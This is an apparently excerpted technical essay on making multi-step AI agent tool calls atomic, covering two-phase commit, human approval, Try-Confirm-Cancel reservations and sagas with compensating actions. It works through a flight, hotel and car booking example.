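Agents, however, mostly reach their tools through other interfaces. None of MCP's four labels indicates whether a tool can prepare. An author could publish "prepare", "commit" and "roll back" as three separate tools, but an agent's runtime would then need custom code for every such service, written around that author's own conventions for what "prepared" means and how long it lasts. Adding a prepare message to a tool protocol would be easy, but the airline would still have to build a booking system that supports it, which is the harder part.

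### Why independent companies rarely take part

Pat Helland, an engineer who spent most of his almost 40-year career building transaction systems, became a well-known critic of transactions that span many machines. In the abstract of his 2007 paper *Life beyond Distributed Transactions*, he compared platforms for distributed transactions to the Maginot Line, the French border fortifications that the German army bypassed in 1940. He observed that developers of large applications did not use distributed transactions.

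In his update of *Life Beyond Distributed Transactions* about ten years later, Helland argues that in most such systems the failure of a single machine stalls the commit, so the system is down more often the larger it gets. He compares this to an aeroplane that needs all its engines to fly and becomes less dependable with every engine added. If each service is available 99% of the time and they fail independently, all three services in a transaction are available at once 97.0% of the time, and all ten in a larger one 90.4%.

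Helland also points out that an application may have to cross trust boundaries, different platforms and separately operated zones, where distributed transactions are often not an option. For agents, this seems more important than his argument about availability, since he was thinking about applications spread over thousands of machines, while a trip involves three companies and a traveller could live with 97% availability. With two-phase commit, any customer's coordinator could lock an airline's seats, and the airline could not release them without breaking its promise. A buggy agent or a competitor could prepare every seat on a flight and never send a decision. The airline would also lose sales if a computer it does not run crashed. It seems unlikely to accept these risks for a $420 ticket.

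Most of these objections disappear when one organisation runs every participant. The locks hold up the organisation's own work, and its staff can restart the coordinator, or read both logs and settle a stuck transaction by hand. Two-phase commit is common in such settings. *It's Time to Move on from Two Phase Commit* (2019), despite its title, lists Oracle, IBM DB2, PostgreSQL, Apache Kafka and Google's Cloud Spanner among the systems that use it. Helland himself credits both Spanner and the Tandem system he worked on in the 1980s with excellent availability.

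In response to complaints about performance, Corbett and colleagues wrote in their 2012 paper on Spanner that they thought it better for programmers to fix slow transactions when bottlenecks appear than to write every program around the lack of transactions. O'Reilly's *Transactions* quotes the passage. The advice suits agents well, because a model that has to repair a half-finished update step by step could make it worse at many points.

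The agent that merges duplicate customer records may have to update separate sales and billing databases and put outgoing emails in a message queue. If all three systems support XA, one coordinator can commit the merge in both databases and release the emails to the queue in a single transaction. An outbox lacks this shared commit when a task involves more than one database. The emails take effect only when the queue delivers them.

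### A person as one more voter

Two-phase commit can include a human approver without changes to the protocol. The coordinator sends the person a summary and counts their "yes" or "no" as a vote. As with any participant, a "no" aborts the transaction, and the coordinator can treat a long silence as a "no" and roll everything back. The runtime should write the approval to a durable log, since the person may not be available to repeat it.

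Waiting for a person's approval can keep records locked for too long. If the coordinator asks everyone to vote at once, the three booking systems vote within a fraction of a second and then wait for the approver. A 20-minute review holds their locks about 6,000 times as long as the 0.2-second exchange above. If the hotel's record for a popular night normally receives a booking request every ten seconds, 120 requests would queue up or fail during the review. The hotel's system could not withdraw to release its lock, because it has already voted yes.

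The operator could ask the person after the agent has done the provisional work but before the coordinator sends any prepare requests. The locks would last just as long, since databases usually take them when a transaction first touches a record. But each participant could still abort on its own, so a hotel could set a time limit of, say, two minutes.

The coordinator can instead ask for approval before the agent touches any of the booking systems. The locks then last only for the systems' processing time, but the price or seat the person approved may be gone by the time the systems vote. The coordinator should therefore commit only if the final bookings match what the person approved, and ask again if they don't. For reviews that take minutes, asking first is probably the only order that the hotel's other customers would tolerate.

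### The limit for services that cannot prepare

Most external services offer a single operation that takes effect at once or fails. Suppose a task needs two such actions, A and B, and neither can be undone. If each might fail, no procedure can guarantee that both happen or neither does. If the runtime sends A first and A succeeds, B may still fail, leaving only A done. The same problem arises if it sends B first. If it sends both together, one may succeed while the other fails.

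Better coordination can't remove this possibility. The only way to be certain whether B will succeed is to perform it, and by then B is final. The runtime could first check whether the hotel has a room, but someone else may take the room before the booking. To prevent this, the service would have to hold the room for the caller, which is a form of prepare.

The size of the problem depends on how often actions fail. Suppose each of two actions succeeds 98% of the time, failures are independent, and the runtime always receives the result (lost replies make the problem worse). If the runtime sends the actions in turn and stops at the first failure, both succeed in 0.98 × 0.98 = 96.04% of cases. In 2% of cases, the first fails and the second is never sent. In the remaining 0.98 × 0.02 = 1.96%, the first succeeds and the second fails.

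| How the runtime sends the two actions | Both happen | Neither happens | Only one happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| In turn, stopping at the first failure | 96.04% | 2.00% | 1.96% |
| Both at once | 96.04% | 0.04% | 3.92% |

Out of 10,000 tasks, 196 would end with only one of the two actions done. Sending both at once is faster but doubles that number, because the runtime can't hold back the second action if the first fails.

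If an agent takes n actions in turn and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of a partial result is p − pⁿ. For three actions at 98% this is 3.9%, and for ten it is 16.3%. An agent that makes many irreversible calls in sequence will therefore leave partial results fairly often, even if every service is quite reliable.

When some calls are less reliable than others, making the least reliable one first reduces the chance of a partial result. If one action succeeds 90% of the time and the other 98%, sending the less reliable one first gives a partial result in 0.90 × 0.02 = 1.8% of cases, compared with 0.98 × 0.10 = 9.8% if it is sent second. Retrying also helps if the failure was temporary, for example because a server was overloaded, but not if the hotel is full.

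### Admitting one participant that cannot prepare

Two-phase commit can accommodate one service that can't prepare its action. The coordinator first prepares all the other participants, so that each can still commit or roll back. It then performs that action. If the action succeeds, the others commit, and if it fails, they roll back. Vendors call this the last-resource technique, or sometimes the last resource gambit.

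It suits a common kind of task, in which an agent makes one outside booking and several changes to the company's own records. The runtime prepares the updates to the expense database and the calendar, calls the airline last, and commits the updates only if the airline accepts. Under XA, however, a participant receives no further work on its part of the transaction once the commit protocol has begun, so the runtime can't add the ticket number to the expense record then and has to store it in a separate step afterwards.

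The technique is weaker than full two-phase commit because the decision and the record of it are in different places. Red Hat's *About the LRCO Optimization for Single-phase Commit (1PC)* describes a sequence in which the coordinator writes its log only after the last resource has committed. If the coordinator crashes between that commit and the log write, it finds no commit record on restart and rolls back the other participants, even though the airline has sold the ticket. Red Hat warns that certain errors can produce inconsistent outcomes and advises using the technique only as a last resort.

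Oracle's *Optimizations for a Non-XA Resource* recommends a variant that closes this gap by storing the commit record in the last resource. If that resource is a database, the record and the data can commit together, and the coordinator can look for the record after a crash. An airline is unlikely to let a customer write log records into its database, so an agent's runtime would usually have to use the weaker version.

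Atomikos, which makes transaction software, says the technique is only really safe when the whole transaction involves one resource, in which case there is nothing to coordinate. This is a fair description of what the plain version can guarantee, but the practical risk from crashes is tiny. If a coordinator crashes once a month and the gap lasts 10 milliseconds, a crash would hit the gap in about one task in 260 million. A lost reply from the airline is much more likely. Microsoft's *Single-Phase Commit*, which covers the related case of a transaction with a single participant, acknowledges that a coordinator that loses contact after sending the commit request cannot reliably recover the outcome.

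The technique works with at most one service that can't prepare, because only one service can go last. If neither the airline nor the hotel can prepare, whichever booking the runtime makes first becomes final while the other company may still refuse. This is the two-action case again, with its 1.96% rate of partial results. IBM's *Using one-phase and two-phase commit resources in the same transaction* allows any number of participants that can prepare but only one that can't, and Oracle's software rejects a second one with an error message. For the trip, at least two of the three companies would have to let the runtime hold a booking and later confirm or cancel it.

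## Reservations in place of a prepare phase

Airlines, hotels and payment firms are unlikely to accept an outside coordinator, but many already let customers hold something for a limited time and pay later. Try-Confirm-Cancel (TCC) uses these holds in place of the vote in two-phase commit. The caller asks each service for a reservation, a temporary claim on a seat, a room or a sum of money. If every service grants one, the caller confirms them all; otherwise it cancels the reservations it has or lets them expire.

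### How Try-Confirm-Cancel works

Pardon and Pautasso (2014), in *Atomic Distributed Transactions*, designed a version for ordinary web services. For the trip, it would run as follows.

1. The agent asks the airline for a seat. The airline sets one aside and returns a web address for the booking, along with the time at which the reservation expires.
2. The agent does the same with the hotel and the car firm.
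3. If all three grant a reservation, the agent passes the addresses and expiry times to a coordinator, which logs them and sends each company a confirmation.
4. If the agent gives up before step 3, each company cancels its own reservation at expiry.

The agent can also cancel early, which Pardon and Pautasso treat as a courtesy that lets the company resell the seat sooner. The company may ignore the cancellation without affecting the outcome. Repeating a confirmation has no further effect, so the coordinator can resend one after a crash or a lost reply.

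The companies don't need to know that they are taking part in a transaction. The airline deals as usual with a customer who reserves a seat and then pays for it. Pautasso and Babazadeh, in *The Atomic Web Browser*, had already applied the idea to a person who makes reservations on several websites, which the browser then confirms together. The trip agent would do much the same, with a language model choosing the sites.

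### A reservation compared with a yes vote

A hotel that votes yes in two-phase commit must hold the room until the coordinator's decision arrives. With a reservation, it holds the room only until a time limit expires, so if the coordinator crashes, the hotel can release the room after, say, 30 minutes.

A reservation also blocks fewer people than a lock does. In the earlier example of a 20-minute review, a lock on the hotel's availability record held up 120 booking requests. A reservation takes one room off sale, and other guests can still book the rest. TCC gives up isolation, since other travellers can see that the room is taken, but the hotel wants them to see this.

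The drawback is that a confirmation can fail. Pardon and Pautasso call this "the tricky part" in *Transactions for the REST of Us* (2016): the airline may accept its confirmation just before the car firm's reservation expires. A coordinator can reduce the risk by checking the expiry times first and giving up if any is too close. They expect such measures to make mixed outcomes, where only some of the reservations are confirmed, very rare. That seems plausible for failures caused by expiry, but real services also refuse confirmations for other reasons.

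For example, Duffel, a company that gives programs access to many airlines' booking systems, lists in *Payments* several reasons why a customer may be unable to pay for a held flight: the deadline may have passed, the order may no longer exist, or the airline may have changed the schedule or the price. A participant that had voted yes in two-phase commit could not normally back out for any of these reasons.

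### Holds that services already offer

Card payments are the most familiar case. When a hotel authorises a guest's card, the bank sets the money aside, and the hotel later collects, or "captures", all or part of it. According to Stripe's *Place a hold on a payment method*, an authorisation usually lasts seven days for online payments and two for most in-person ones. If the merchant doesn't capture the money in time, the payment is cancelled and the customer can spend the money again.

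A reservation can become unreliable before its stated period ends. PayPal authorises payments for 29 days but recommends capture within the first three. After that, success depends on a risk assessment and on whether the buyer still has the money. The rules also change without notice, so Stripe's *Extended authorizations* advises merchants to read the expiry time on each payment. An agent's runtime should likewise read the expiry time on every reservation it makes.

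Airlines hold seats in a similar way. Duffel's *Holding Orders and Paying Later* gives the example of a business traveller whose manager has yet to approve the trip. The customer pays nothing when reserving the seat, and the airline releases it if the payment deadline passes. The deadline depends on the airline, the fare class and the time of booking, according to AirGateway, another booking platform. The price may change during the hold, because some airlines guarantee it only until an earlier deadline and others don't guarantee it at all. In Duffel's sample order, the price guarantee ends 19 days before the hold.

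Online shops offer a weaker guarantee than a reservation. The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a common interface for shopping through AI agents and other platforms, lets an agent fill in a checkout and then complete or cancel it. A checkout expires after six hours by default, according to UCP's *Schema Reference*. In UCP's *Checkout Capability*, the status "ready for complete" means the shop has all the information it needs, but the standard errors still include out-of-stock items and failed payments. The agent should therefore treat the checkout as a draft unless the shop promises to set the goods aside. OpenAI's *Agentic Checkout Spec* defines similar create, complete and cancel operations for purchases in ChatGPT.

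Booking.com's *Orders FAQs* describes a token that an agent must obtain before booking a hotel and use within 15 minutes. The token reduces errors caused by price changes and other people's bookings, but Booking.com does not claim that it eliminates them.

| Feature | How long it lasts | Cost to the customer | What happens at expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online card authorisation | Usually 7 days | The customer can't spend the money elsewhere | The payment lapses and the money becomes available again |
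| Held fare | Until the airline's deadline | No payment yet, but the price may rise | The airline releases the seat |
| Shop checkout | 6 hours by default | No payment yet | The agent has to start a new checkout |
| Hotel order token | 15 minutes | No payment yet | The agent has to request a new token |

Doing nothing doesn't always cancel the purchase. Stripe is testing an option that captures the money automatically about six hours before an authorisation expires. Booking.com's *Payment timings* describes hotel bookings that charge the traveller later, but before the free cancellation period ends. If an agent crashes after making such a booking, the traveller pays for the room, whereas with a TCC reservation the room would go back on sale.

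A merchant's settings can also remove the hold. WooCommerce's *Authorize and Capture Guide* warns shops that payments for purchases made through agents are captured automatically, whatever the shop's plugin settings, unless the shop has turned on manual capture in its Stripe dashboard. The runtime therefore has to check what each service does by default before relying on expiry to cancel a reservation.

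### When the reviewer takes longer than the hold

Suppose all three companies in the trip example grant 30-minute holds. The agent reserves the flight at 12:00, the hotel at 12:02 and the car at 12:04, and sends a summary to a reviewer at 12:05. The reviewer approves the trip at 12:50, after all three reservations have expired. In Pardon and Pautasso's design, the coordinator then returns a "not found" error, which means every company has cancelled. The traveller has no trip but has paid nothing, so the outcome is still all-or-nothing.

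An approval at 12:31 could do more harm, because the flight reservation would have expired at 12:30 while the hotel and car reservations were still valid. A coordinator that tried to confirm all three without checking the times would book a room and a car for someone with no flight. The coordinator should therefore use the earliest expiry time, 12:30, as the deadline for all three. If it allows a minute for the confirmations, the reviewer has 24 minutes, from 12:05 to 12:29.

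If reviews usually take 45 minutes, reserving everything again will repeat the problem. The agent could ask for longer holds, which Pardon and Pautasso suggest a company might grant for a fee. It could also replace each hold shortly before it expires, but another customer might take the seat in between, and the airline would probably object if the agent kept doing this.

If a review will be slow, the agent should ask for approval before it reserves anything, as with two-phase commit. The reviewer could approve any morning flight under $450 and a total of up to $900, and the agent would then make and confirm matching reservations within seconds. If some holds last for days and others for minutes, the agent can take the long ones before the review and the short ones after it.

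### When the second confirmation fails

Now suppose the reviewer approves at 12:20, well within the limit. The coordinator confirms the flight, and the airline charges $420. The hotel then refuses to confirm the booking. Retrying could work if the cause were a brief fault, but not if the hotel has cancelled the booking.

If the coordinator stops there, the traveller has a paid flight, no room, and a car on hold until 12:34. If it had sent all three confirmations at once, the traveller would also have a confirmed $150 car booking. In Pardon and Pautasso's design, the coordinator reports such cases as a "conflict" and can return a log showing which confirmations succeeded, but a person has to make the repairs.

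That person has to be on the traveller's side, most likely the agent's operator, because the airline has sold an ordinary ticket and doesn't know that the traveller needed a hotel, and the hotel doesn't know about the flight. For the next 14 minutes, the operator can look for another room and still use the reserved car. If no hotel is suitable, the operator can cancel the flight within 24 hours for a full refund and let the car reservation expire, so the traveller loses no money. But cancelling the flight is now a compensating action and depends on the airline's terms. As Pardon and Pautasso point out in their 2016 article, a company may charge for cancelling a final booking but not for cancelling a reservation.

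The order of confirmations affects how much a failure costs. Of the three companies, only the hotel charges a cancellation fee, $45. If the coordinator confirms the hotel last and any company refuses, the traveller can cancel the earlier bookings for free. If it confirms the hotel second and the car firm then refuses, the traveller has to pay the $45.

With some services, the coordinator can't safely repeat a confirmation. Duffel warns that a payment for a held flight may have gone through at the airline even if the request ends in a server error, and asks customers to contact support before trying again. Pardon and Pautasso's recovery procedure depends on safe repetition, so an agent's runtime can't apply it unchanged to these holds.

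### What unused reservations cost other people

Requesting a reservation takes an agent almost no effort, so an agent comparing five hotels may well reserve a room at each and keep one. The other four hotels can't sell those rooms in the meantime.

The average number of rooms on hold is the number of holds per hour times the length of each hold in hours. A hotel that receives 30 holds an hour, each lasting 30 minutes, has 15 rooms on hold on average. If one hold in five leads to a booking, 12 of those rooms are held for guests who will never book. On a busy night, the hotel may turn away people who would have paid.

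Cutting the hold to ten minutes would reduce the average number of rooms on hold from 15 to five. Keeping 30-minute holds would give the same result if agents cancelled the ones they didn't want after five minutes. The 24 unwanted holds an hour would occupy two rooms on average, and the six that lead to bookings would occupy three. Cancelling early doesn't affect whether a transaction is all-or-nothing, but it could determine whether hotels keep offering holds long enough for a person to review them.

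Reservations can also tie up customers' money. If five hotels each authorise $300 on the traveller's card, the traveller can't spend that $1,500 while the agent chooses one room. Cancelling a hold may not free the money immediately. Mollie's *Place a hold for a payment* says the company can't guarantee a release, because the customer's bank decides if and when to lift the hold.

A company's budget can get stuck in a similar way. In *From Conversations to Commitments*, Eberhardt and Habiba (2026) describe a design in which an airline's agent books rooms for stranded passengers at three competing hotels. Before accepting an offer, the airline sets aside the most the booking could cost and holds that money until the hotel sends a final decision. It holds the money even after the hotel's deadline passes, because a confirmation may already be on its way. *When AI Agents Commit* (2026) has a similar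 rule, under which a timeout alone never justifies a replacement reservation. Both rules protect the buyer from paying twice, but a hotel that never replies could tie up the budget indefinitely. Eberhardt and Habiba have not built this part of their system, so it is unclear how often that would happen.

Suppliers have several defences against unused holds, and each has a drawback for agents.

- Short expiry times return stock to sale quickly but leave less time for review.
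- Fees discourage speculative holds. At $5 each, five hotel holds would cost $25, of which $20 would be wasted. But an abandoned task would then leave a residue even if every reservation expired as planned.
- Quotas limit how many holds one customer can have at a time. They work only if the supplier can recognise the same customer behind several accounts or agents.
- Some suppliers don't offer holds at all on certain products. Duffel marks each fare to show whether it requires immediate payment.

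Stripe also warns that card networks may restrict $1 authorisation holds that the merchant doesn't intend to capture. Suppliers will probably tighten all of these limits if agents become common, because a program can request hundreds of holds in the time a person takes to make one.

### Which agent tasks can use reservations

Reservations suit tasks in which the agent claims something scarce from a seller, such as a flight, room or rental car, or pays by card. An organisation can also add reservations to its own systems. For example, a purchasing agent could reserve part of a department's budget and some warehouse stock, then confirm both once a manager approves.

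Even among payment methods, some don't allow holds. Stripe doesn't support separate authorisation and capture for direct debits from US bank accounts or for iDEAL, a Dutch bank payment method. If the traveller's hotel accepts only those methods, the agent can't hold the money before taking it.

Many other actions, such as publishing a post, deleting a record or changing someone's access rights, rarely have a temporary version that the caller can confirm later. An email can be saved as a draft, but this reserves nothing. Since nobody else can take the email's place, the agent loses little by keeping the draft in its own outbox until everything else has succeeded.

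If a task includes one action that the agent can't reserve, such as a bank transfer, the agent can still use the last-resource technique, with reservations in place of prepared participants. If the transfer fails, the reservations expire and nothing has to be undone. But if the transfer succeeds and the hotel then refuses to confirm, someone has to get the money back.

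## Sagas: undoing committed steps with compensating actions

Many services support neither two-phase commit voting nor reservations, so a booking or payment is committed as soon as the agent makes it. A saga pairs each such step with a compensating action that counteracts it, such as a cancellation or refund. If a later step fails, the runtime runs the compensating actions for the steps already committed.

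### Why long transactions needed another design

Sagas were developed in database research to reduce waiting. In *SAGAS*, Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987) observed that long-lived transactions hold database resources and significantly delay shorter, more common transactions. Suppose a bank adds interest to 100,000 accounts in a single transaction that takes an hour. A customer whose record is locked can't withdraw money until the whole transaction commits. If the bank updates each account in a separate transaction, each takes 36 milliseconds, and the customer hardly notices the wait.

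When the work is split, a failure halfway leaves some accounts with interest and others without. Garcia-Molina and Salem therefore proposed guaranteeing that either all the transactions in the sequence complete, or the system runs compensating transactions to amend the partial execution. Other transactions may run in between. Garcia-Molina and Salem also discussed how to run sagas on a database that doesn't directly support them, as an agent's runtime usually has to do. The runtime needs only the airline's ordinary booking and cancellation operations.

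Sagas can be worthwhile even where full rollback is available. *Consistency and Correctness in Data-Oriented Workflow Systems* (2026) reports an experiment that ran an online shop's workload first with each workflow as a single transaction, then with sagas. Single transactions worked better when few workflows competed for the same records. Sagas completed more work and avoided aborts when many competed or when steps took a long time. An agent's steps are long by database standards because the language model has to choose each one, so a company might prefer sagas for agents even on databases it owns.

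### The two permitted histories

In the notation of DevPath's *Long-Lived Transactions and Sagas*, a saga has steps T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ, and each step Tᵢ has a compensating action Cᵢ. The guarantee permits two kinds of history:

- T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ (every step commits)
- T₁, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₁ (the first j steps commit, the next one fails, and the runtime compensates for all j in reverse order)

The failed step, Tⱼ₊₁, needs no compensating action because it is a transaction and has no lasting effect if it fails. This assumes the runtime can determine that the step failed, which may be impossible if the reply is lost. The runtime needs the last compensating action, Cₙ, only if the saga is part of a larger task that fails later.

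*Recovery within Long Running Transactions*, a survey by Colombo and Pace, describes how a system stores each step's compensating action when the step completes. The system runs the stored actions if a step fails and discards them if the whole saga succeeds. For a hotel booking, the system also has to store the booking reference, which it needs to cancel the room.

The reverse order matters when later steps build on earlier ones. In Colombo and Pace's example, a bookshop takes books out of stock and then packs them. If the courier booking fails, the shop has to unpack the books before it adds them back to the stock count. If the unpacking fails, raising the count would be wrong, because the books are still in a box. Some systems compensate in parallel for steps that ran in parallel. Colombo and Pace found four ordering rules in the literature and no general preference among them.

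### Going back or going forward

Backward recovery runs the compensating actions back to the start, which leaves the traveller without a trip. In forward recovery, the runtime keeps the committed steps and finds a way to finish.

Forward recovery often relies on a save-point, a durable record of progress from which the runtime can resume. Suppose the runtime makes a save-point after the agent has booked the flight and the hotel. The agent then rents a car, but the insurer refuses to cover that model. The runtime cancels the car, returns to the save-point with the flight and hotel still booked, and lets the agent rent a different model and insure it. The history is T₁, T₂, T₃, C₃, T₃′, T₄, where T₃′ is the second rental. If the runtime makes a save-point after every step and every step is sure to succeed eventually, it needs no compensating actions.

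If no rental car is available anywhere, repeating the rental step does not help, but a different step might. *Global Scheduling for Flexible Transactions in Heterogeneous Distributed Database Systems* (Zhang, Nodine and Bhargava, 2001) gives the example of a travel program that tries to rent a car and, failing that, books a limousine to and from the hotel. Such a "flexible transaction" may commit once one acceptable set of steps has committed and the system has aborted or undone everything it tried outside that set. Language models are good at suggesting alternative steps, but the traveller should decide which ones are acceptable.

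Backward recovery is stricter because it requires every compensating action to eventually succeed. If the runtime cancels the hotel but can never cancel the flight, the history is T₁, T₂, C₂, which violates the guarantee. Korth, Levy and Silberschatz (1990), in *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions*, therefore require a system to finish any compensation it starts. A transaction can commit or abort, and compensation lets the system reverse that choice later, but they saw no sense in aborting the reversal too. After a crash, the system should resume an unfinished compensation from its saved state.

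Within one database, designers can largely ensure that compensating actions succeed, but across independent systems this is an assumption. Zhang and colleagues assume that a compensating action will succeed if the system retries it persistently, but a hotel that has stopped accepting cancellations will refuse every retry.

### The trip when no car is available

For the trip from the first section, the runtime's log might read as follows.

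1. Saga begins.
2. Flight booked for $420. To compensate: cancel the flight.
3. Hotel booked for $300. To compensate: cancel the hotel.
4. Car booking refused: no cars available.
5. Decision: compensate.
6. Hotel cancelled, $255 refunded.
7. Flight cancelled, $420 refunded.
8. Saga ends, compensated.

The hotel's $45 fee remains after both cancellations. If the runtime crashes after line 6, it finds on restart that the hotel has been cancelled but the flight has not, and it then cancels the flight.

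Strictly following the reverse order could cost far more than $45. If the hotel's system is down for a day and the runtime keeps retrying line 6, the 24 hours for a full flight refund may pass before the runtime reaches the flight. Neither cancellation depends on the other, so the runtime should send both at once, or cancel the flight first because its deadline is closer.

The order of the bookings also affects what the cancellations leave behind. If the agent had tried the car first, this failure would have cost nothing, because there would have been nothing to cancel. As with confirming reservations, booking the hotel last would avoid its cancellation fee whichever company refused.

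### An email sent too early

Suppose the agent sends the confirmation email after booking the hotel and before trying to book the car. When the car firm refuses, the runtime has to compensate for three steps, including the email. It can send a second email saying that the trip is off, but if the recipient has already moved a meeting because of the first one, the meeting will stay moved unless someone reschedules it.

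A second email might be enough to compensate for one sent to a colleague, but not for one that disclosed a confidential price. If the car booking fails after that email is sent, the runtime can neither complete the saga nor adequately undo it. Sending the email last avoids this problem, because by then the car firm has either accepted or refused the booking.

### Putting the irreversible step after everything that may fail

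In *A transaction model for multidatabase systems*, Mehrotra, Rastogi and colleagues (1992) presented a model whose steps could be either compensatable or retriable. Zhang and colleagues use both classes and a third, the pivot.

| Class | Definition | Example | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compensatable | A later action can counteract the step after it commits | A hotel booking that the guest can cancel | First |
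| Pivot | No action can counteract the step, and repeating it may never succeed | Buying a nonrefundable plane ticket, which may sell out | After all compensatable steps |
| Retriable | The step is sure to succeed after a finite number of attempts | Paying money into a bank account | Last |

The runtime can always undo the committed steps if the saga fails at or before the pivot, and it can always finish the remaining steps once the pivot succeeds.

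A transfer of $100 between two banks shows why the order matters. The withdrawal isn't retriable, because it may fail for lack of funds, but it is compensatable, because the bank can put the money back. Zhang and colleagues treat the deposit as retriable because accounts usually have no upper limit. But the deposit isn't compensatable, because the recipient may spend the $100 before the compensating action arrives, and taking it back would then push the balance below zero. The program should therefore withdraw first and deposit second.

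If the traveller picks a cheaper, nonrefundable flight, the flight becomes the pivot. The agent should then book the hotel and car first, buy the ticket next, and send the email last. If the flight has sold out, the runtime cancels the car for free and the hotel for $45. If the purchase succeeds, only the email remains, and the runtime can resend it until the mail server accepts it. Resending won't work if the address is invalid, so the agent should check the address before buying the ticket.

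According to Zhang and colleagues, Mehrotra and colleagues found that this guarantee can hold for a class of transactions that each have at most one pivot. Flexible transactions extend that class by allowing alternative steps. If the hotel is also nonrefundable and the agent has no alternative, the task is subject to the same limit as the last-resource technique, because only one action can go last.

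The rule is harder to follow when one step needs information from another. The agent needs the flight times to choose the hotel nights, but it can look up the flight without buying it, book the hotel for the matching nights, and then buy the ticket. If the flight sells out in the meantime, that costs only the $45 fee.

Microsoft's *Saga distributed transactions pattern*, a guide for software developers, defines "pivot" more loosely. The pivot can be the point of no return, but it can also be the last step that the system can undo or the first that it can retry. Because a "pivot" in Microsoft's sense may still be reversible, developers who work from both definitions should check which one a tool uses.

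### What other people do with unfinished results

A saga has no isolation between its steps. Each step's result is visible as soon as it commits, and other people may act on it before the saga fails. arc42's *saga pattern*, a reference page for software architects, lists states others have already observed among the things that remain after compensation. Microsoft lists three typical problems.

A dirty read occurs when someone reads a result that the saga later reverses. Suppose a purchasing agent orders 50 laptops and adds them to the stock forecast. A salesperson sees the forecast and promises 20 of them to a customer. The agent's payment then fails. The runtime cancels the order and corrects the forecast, but the promise to the customer still stands.

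In a lost update, one change overwrites another. Suppose the agent raises a price from $10 to $12, and a manager then sets it to $13. If the saga fails and the compensating action restores the $10 price, it erases the manager's change along with the agent's.

A nonrepeatable read affects the saga itself. It happens when someone changes a value between two of the saga's steps that read it. For example, the agent might plan a purchase around a budget of $1,000 and find only $600 when it comes to pay.

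Microsoft also describes several countermeasures. The agent could mark the 50 laptops as "pending", which Microsoft calls a semantic lock, so the salesperson knows not to promise them. It could update the forecast only after the payment, when the order is certain. Changes that give the same result in any order, such as adding and subtracting stock, avoid lost updates. For a high-risk change, the operator could use a distributed transaction instead of a saga.

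All of these require some control over the data. An operator can add a "pending" mark to its own forecast and make its sales software take the mark into account, but it can't add one to the hotel's availability record.

### When compensation leaves later work valid

Korth, Levy and Silberschatz worked out when a system can remove one transaction and leave other people's later work valid. They call the transaction to be reversed T and its compensating transaction CT. The dependent transactions, written dep(T), are those that read data T had changed. A compensating transaction has to satisfy three constraints:

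- If no other transaction used a piece of data in between, T followed by CT must leave it exactly as it was.
- Other transactions must see the data either before CT or after it, and never halfway through.
- If a rule held at the start and the dependent transactions also ensured it, CT must not break it. For example, a cancellation must not leave a flight with more reserved seats than the aeroplane has.

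These constraints still allow the dependent transactions to end up with a different result than they would have had without T. Korth and colleagues therefore define a stricter property, soundness. Let S be the starting state, X the history that includes T, dep(T) and CT, and Y some history of dep(T) alone. Then X is sound if

X(S) = Y(S)

In other words, the data must end up as they could have done if T had never happened.

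They prove that a history is sound if every operation of CT commutes with every operation of the dependent transactions, meaning that the two give the same result in either order. In one of their examples, T adds 2 to a number a, a dependent transaction adds another number b to a, and CT subtracts 2. If a starts at 10 and b is 5, a becomes 12, then 17, then 15. Without T and CT, a would also end at 15, because additions and subtractions commute.

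Their airline example fails the test. A flight has 100 seats, 95 of them reserved, and the system has so far rejected ten requests.

| Event | Reserved seats | Rejected requests |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 95 | 10 |
| T reserves 5 seats | 100 | 10 |
| Another customer asks for 3 seats and is turned away | 100 | 11 |
| CT cancels the 5 seats | 95 | 11 |
| Result if T had never happened | 98 | 10 |

The cancellation worked correctly, but three people who could have flown have no seats. Cancelling and reserving do not commute here, because the reservation program checks whether enough seats are left, and the result depends on which runs first. If only 90 seats had been reserved at the start, both requests would have fitted, and the history would have been sound.

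Korth and colleagues say the airline result is "not sound but is nevertheless intuitively acceptable". The airline broke no rule, since it never sold more than 100 seats. They define weaker forms of soundness, which require the two results to agree only on the properties that matter. A compensating transaction can also repair some of the damage. For example, a transaction that cancels a reservation can give the seats to people on a waiting list.

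An agent's operator should make compensating actions relative where possible. Subtracting the 50 laptops from the forecast preserves other people's changes, which restoring yesterday's forecast would erase. Korth and colleagues also recommend showing unfinished results only to transactions that meet their conditions and making all others wait, but an operator can't enforce this on external services. For example, a travel-booking agent's runtime can't control who sees a hotel's availability or find out who was turned away.

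### How often all the compensating actions succeed

Suppose a task fails after five committed steps and each compensating action succeeds 98% of the time. If the failures are independent, the chance that all five succeed is 0.98⁵, or 90.4%. The runtime would therefore fail to reverse at least one step in nearly one in ten such tasks.

| Compensating actions needed | Chance that all succeed |
|---|---|
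| 1 | 98.0% |
| 3 | 94.1% |
| 5 | 90.4% |
| 10 | 81.7% |

The effect on the whole workload is smaller, because most tasks never need compensation. If one task in ten fails after its fifth step, about 96 out of 10,000 tasks end with something left to repair. That rate may be tolerable for hotel bookings but would be high for payroll.

How much retrying helps depends on why the actions fail. If all failures are temporary and independent, a single retry raises each action's success rate to 99.96% and the chance that all five succeed to 99.8%. If half the failures are permanent, such as a hotel refusing to cancel after its deadline, retries can't raise an action's success rate above 99%, or the chance that all five succeed above 95.1%.

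Real failures also tend to happen together. If the agent's login expires, all five cancellations may fail at once. Fewer tasks would then have a failed cancellation than the calculation for independent failures predicts, but those tasks would have more to repair.

In Colombo and Pace's bookshop example, the system notifies a human operator when a compensating action fails. The operator needs to know which steps committed, which ones the runtime has reversed, and what the other company replied, so the log should record all three.

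### Whether compensation counts as undoing

In *Deconstructing databases with Jim Gray*, a 2006 interview in The Register, Gray said that researchers had spent more than 25 years trying to build transactions out of smaller transactions, without much success. He said that workflow systems had mostly adopted the approach accountants had described to database researchers at the start. An accountant who finds a wrong entry leaves it in the books and adds a second entry to correct it. "You really can't undo the transaction," Gray said. A system can only run a new transaction that reverses the effects as well as possible.

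According to Gray, a program can undo changes inside the computer system, such as a flipped magnetic spot on a disk, but not effects outside it, such as a hole drilled in metal. Those effects have to be compensated for outside the system, and in some cases the software can only report that it can't compensate and that a person must intervene.

A year earlier, Butler, Hoare and Ferreira (2005), in *A trace semantics for long-running transactions*, had presented a mathematical model in which a failed saga amounts to nothing at all. They used a process algebra, a notation that describes a program by the sequences of actions it can perform. An action A and its compensation A° form a pair, and the model may delete both from a sequence if no action in between interferes with the compensation. For the failed trip, the deletions run:

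1. Book flight, book hotel, cancel hotel, cancel flight.
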